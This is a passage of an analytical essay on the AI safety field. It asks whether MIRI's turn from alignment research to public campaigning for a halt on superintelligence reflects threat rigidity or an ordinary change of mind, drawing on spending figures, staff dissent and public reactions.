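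This could produce another loss like that of 2022. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80 percent of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI too. One commenter on a draft reported a 10 percent estimate from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Such a crash would in one respect be a more informative test of threat rigidity than FTX's collapse, because it would threaten the field's income while probably making AGI look further away. In late 2022, the threat to funding and the threat from AGI grew at the same time.

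### Where money and threat overlap

Funding explains some insularity and narrow research agendas better than fear does. Whether or not anyone feels threatened, a grantmaker with little time has good reason to rely on people it knows, and applicants have good reason to propose work it likes. Secure funding, rather than fear of losing income, also explains why MIRI could turn its practice of withholding results into a formal policy in 2018.

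Threat rigidity and dependence on funders are hardest to tell apart when a group's main donor leaves, because the loss also threatens the group's vital interests. Both explanations then predict less varied research. If threat rigidity is the cause, the group should fall back on the research it knows best, even if no remaining funder wants it, whereas if dependence is the cause, it should drop that research and learn whatever the next funder prefers. Comparing the applications that former FTX grantees sent to other funders in 2023 with the plans FTX had approved would show which happened.

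## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn to public campaigning

When MIRI gave up its main software project in December 2020, it had money but no plan it believed in. Over the next two years, its senior staff looked for better approaches, talked with other researchers, and continued Agent Foundations and what remained of the 2017 research on a smaller scale. By MIRI's later figures, annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI ended 2022 with 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets, according to Roko, a forum user who wanted to know what the institute was now doing.

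### From despair to a little hope

MIRI's public writing in these years was bleak. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that people could only hope for a miracle and try to be ready for it. On April Fools' Day 2022 he posted a mock announcement that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity", and some readers took it as a real surrender. In his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published the same year, he argued that humanity would have to align a dangerously capable AI on the first critical try, with little time to prepare.

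The 1981 model predicts that a group expecting to lose will become less cohesive and less tightly controlled. MIRI did shrink while it was most pessimistic, but the failure of its largest project is enough to explain that.

The mood changed a little in 2023. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and Yudkowsky began speaking to much larger audiences. In March he published an article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. According to Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December Malo Bourgon of MIRI attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck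 Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

Bourgon, who had just moved from chief operating officer to chief executive, announced the new strategy in January 2024. Soares became president. Bourgon gave two main reasons for the new strategy. MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers had reacted to warnings about extinction more reasonably than it expected. In a poll that fall, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

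MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better and could keep it secure. Failing that, it wanted an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to stop AI development later. MIRI did not want the halt to last forever, and said it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Research remained one of its three objectives, but Bourgon expected it to rank below policy and communications. He admitted that political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

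### A book, a budget and a film

MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring. Its new technical governance team, which studies how governments could regulate AI and verify compliance with an agreement, began with two people and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. A MIRI communications staff member told Roko that the organization still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI (2024) reported in its year-end update that it had just over two years of reserves, enough to put off a planned fundraiser. But it did not know how many donors who had funded alignment research would also fund campaigning.

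In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth, and that governments can still prevent this by stopping its development. Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio all endorsed the book. In a first-anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that Congressman Brad Sherman had held it up in the chambers of Congress in January 2026. The governance team published a draft treaty alongside the book. Its researchers think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist.

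MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025* gives the clearest measure of the turn:

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

Research fell from half of MIRI's spending to 23 percent in one year, while advertising rose from $250 to $350,309. The accounts do not separate alignment research from governance research, so they can't show how much alignment work was left. They still describe MIRI's work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", a description that was badly out of date by then.

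MIRI paid for the change partly out of savings, and its net assets fell from $19.7 million at the end of 2023 to $12.4 million two years later. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years of reserves. Its communications team had about seven full-time members, counting Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, though the returning donors gave more money. MIRI received much larger gifts early in 2026 and reported that its reserves had roughly tripled.

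In 2026 MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and published memos for policymakers. Its largest public campaign began in November. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that AI companies have accepted on everyone's behalf, and asks visitors to sign their names against them. MIRI made the campaign, which includes a short film, with an outside agency called Don't Panic. It reportedly intends to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York.

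### Objections from inside and outside

The 2024 announcement included a dissent by one of MIRI's staff. This person agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better at research than at politics and should keep a substantial focus on research. They wanted MIRI to hire more people to run experiments and work on technical questions that regulators would have to answer, such as how to measure whether a model meets a safety standard. They also wanted it to aim its arguments at government scientists, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. In their view, the public campaign relied on philosophical arguments while strong technical evidence was missing. They doubted there would be much regulatory success within one to three years.

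MIRI followed part of this advice, since its governance team does technical research for policymakers. But the 2025 accounts show that it did not keep research at the center. Nearly three years after the announcement, the international halt MIRI wants is still not in place, roughly as the dissenter expected. MIRI had also called success very unlikely, so this alone doesn't show which of them was right about where to put the effort.

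Many readers welcomed the announcement, and some praised the humility it must have taken. Others had doubts. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. Another, who supported the change, wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could learn to do policy. A third asked why an organization that needed to convince decision makers still published its main views on LessWrong. Someone replied that academic publishing is 10 to 100 times slower than writing for the media. Another reader pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades, so a delay of a year or two was a poor excuse.

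The new campaign has also drawn criticism. In the LessWrong post *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) approved of the attempt to reach the public but complained that neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and that the film never explained why superintelligence would kill anyone. Most people already agree that extinction would be bad, so an emotional appeal against it changes few minds. Another commenter thought the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. MIRI could settle the disagreement by testing the film on people who have never heard the argument. In late 2025, it planned to hire someone to measure which messages work.

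### The case against rigidity

MIRI's leaders were frightened. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares stopped paying into his retirement account because of what he expects from AI. He now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Threat rigidity theory predicts that people this alarmed will hold on to what they know best. Instead, MIRI gave lower priority to the research that had been its main activity for a decade and took up treaty drafting, press work and advertising.

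The threat that grew was to humanity, not to MIRI's income. At the end of 2022, MIRI had enough assets to cover almost four years of spending at that year's rate, and it changed course knowing that its old donors might not support the new direction. If threat rigidity applies to fears for humanity at all, it should have appeared in this case.

Soares's retirement savings raise another difficulty for the theory. If he stopped saving around 2016, he was already very afraid two years before MIRI announced its secrecy rule, and he was at least as afraid when MIRI began giving interviews widely. Fear that was present in both periods can't by itself explain why MIRI became secretive and later turned to the public.

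MIRI also became more open, though less than the interviews suggest. It now publishes what it believes and what it wants governments to do. It also published an employee's disagreement with its strategy, which a group that plays down dissent would be unlikely to do. However, it does not fully account for the work behind its conclusions. During the 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects and what each had cost. An employee replied that MIRI didn't publish a complete list, but that secrecy wasn't the reason. The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one at length, and preferred donors who could accept that.

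### The case for rigidity

Viewed more broadly, the turn looks more like narrowing. MIRI put policy, communications and much of its remaining research behind one goal, stopping superintelligence. Its communications team spent 2025 on what MIRI, in a hiring post, called the "singular goal" of launching the book well. In the same post, MIRI first sought applicants from its existing network and among readers' friends, and planned a wider search on sites such as LinkedIn for January. Its chief executive came from inside the organization, and its best-known voices were still Yudkowsky and Soares.

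MIRI had also done outreach before. From about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities interested in reasoning well and preventing human extinction. Yudkowsky became known in those years for his essays for a general audience, so a popular book was a natural project for him.

The most serious evidence for rigidity concerns beliefs. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, observed that the AI Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 was programmed by hand, whereas today's models are neural networks trained on human writing. She argued that almost everything about the technology had changed, yet he and Soares had reached the same conclusions as before. A MIRI employee replied that the type of AI had never mattered much to the argument. The employee said that any system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence would be far easier to build with the wrong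 goals than the right ones, and that neural networks made this worse because nobody designs their inner workings.

If the reply is right, MIRI had no reason to change its conclusion when the technology changed, and its consistency is not a sign of rigidity. But a conclusion that holds for any kind of AI is hard to test on the AI that exists. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's standing statement of its views, says that MIRI could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that it expects a catastrophe if this happens before 2030. Unless MIRI says which findings about current models, if any, would make it noticeably less worried, outsiders cannot tell whether this belief is well supported or one that MIRI has stopped examining.

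### Was campaigning familiar?

Both cases depend on whether campaigning was a well-learned response. Parts of it were:

| Part of the turn | What MIRI already knew | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Essays, talks and interviews | Treaty drafts, policy memos and paid advertising |
| Audience | Possible researchers and donors | Governments and the general public |
| Aim | Preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence | Stopping its development instead of making it safe |
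| People | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon | Communications and governance staff, and an outside agency |
| Beliefs | Alignment is extremely hard | Governments might agree to stop |

MIRI's dominant response in 2022 was research. It had deliberately reduced its outreach in 2013, when it gave up its annual conference and passed its training in reasoning to CFAR. Few organizations instinctively return to something they gave up ten years earlier. If MIRI had responded to its failure in 2020 with another private mathematical program, it would have been a much better example of threat rigidity.

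Even so, MIRI passed over its least familiar option. Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that people should first make themselves more intelligent, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. When one reader asked why MIRI did not work on this directly, others answered that AGI would arrive sooner than such technology, which was decades away. That is a good reason to pass over the option whether or not one is afraid.

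MIRI's work has been so varied that almost anything it did would resemble something in its past. Since 2000 it has tried to speed up AI, turned to making it safe, built communities, done mathematics, written software and run a campaign. It had made a major change about once every five years, so another in 2023 is not very surprising under any explanation.

Gilbert's study of newspapers suggests looking at routines instead. The evidence about MIRI's routines is mixed. Hiring through friends is an old habit there. On the other hand, the employee who discussed the budget said that projects succeed at MIRI when somebody with a clear vision owns them, and that different people and groups champion different projects. That does not sound like control moving to the top, though it is only one person's description. For 2026, the communications team planned to replace its single goal with what it called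 a "multistrategy approach". Concentrating on a book before its release is ordinary project management, and broadening its work again afterward is the opposite of what rigidity predicts.

### An ordinary change of mind

Perhaps fear had little to do with it, and MIRI just followed the evidence as it saw it. A planner who wants to prevent extinction should choose whatever has the best chance of working, however small. Suppose MIRI's estimates had gone like this:

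| Year | Chance that research succeeds | Chance that campaigning succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5% | 0.5% | Research |
| 2022 | 0.7% | 0.5% | Research, barely |
| 2023 | 0.5% | 2% | Campaigning |

The numbers are invented, but they match the order of events. MIRI scaled back its research when the results disappointed it, spent two years without a favorite plan, and began campaigning only after the public reacted better than expected. Bourgon wrote that the situation still looked bleak, but slightly less so than a year before. MIRI therefore turned to campaigning when its fear had eased a little. If alarm had driven the change, it would more likely have come in 2022.

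This explanation also has weaknesses. MIRI explained its reasons after making the change, and almost any decision looks like a sensible response to evidence once its makers have explained it. The evidence was also thin. A popular magazine article and a polite Senate forum show that people will listen, but fall far short of showing that rival governments will sign and enforce a treaty. By December 2025 MIRI could also cite several members of Congress who said the book had influenced their thinking, but it acknowledged that world leaders were nowhere near coordinating.

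Threat could also have helped to produce the change by making MIRI more willing to gamble, as prospect theory would predict, rather than more rigid. This is hard to distinguish from calm planning, because if survival is the only outcome that counts, a careful person would take the same long shot as a desperate one when it offers the best chance.

On the public evidence, an ordinary change of view best explains the timing and direction of the turn. Threat rigidity remains a plausible explanation for MIRI's hiring habits and its beliefs about AI, where the evidence is weaker. Overall, the turn counts moderately against the theory, because MIRI gave up its main activity, which is nearly the opposite of the theory's central prediction.

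### Records that would help

MIRI's finances are unusually easy to examine. Its *Transparency and Financials* links to its tax filings and to an outside accountant's report for every year since 2012. These records show how MIRI spent its money, but not its reasons for spending it that way.

The most useful document would be a list of the plans MIRI considered in 2021 and 2022, with the chance of success it gave each one at the time. Such estimates may exist, since the employee who described the budget said MIRI's staff put odds on their projects and that the odds turn out fairly accurate. A long list with many unfamiliar ideas would count against restriction of information. If MIRI ranked campaigning first only in 2023, after the public reaction, that would support the view that it was updating on new evidence in the ordinary way. If MIRI chose campaigning before it thought campaigning had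 better odds than research, alarm probably pushed it to gamble. Threat rigidity would be the best explanation if the list held only things MIRI had done before, or if MIRI passed over a plan that it rated higher but did not know how to carry out.

Minutes of the meetings would show who took part, when the dissenter objected and whether anything changed as a result. The research proposals that MIRI has turned down since 2023, especially the quick and cheap ones, would also help.

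The evidence is still incomplete. If governments keep refusing to halt AI development, an organization that follows the evidence will eventually lower its estimate of campaigning's chances of success and try something else, as MIRI did with its software work in 2020, while a rigid one will keep campaigning, for example by making another film. Anything MIRI wrote in 2023 about what would persuade it to stop campaigning would make this test much fairer.
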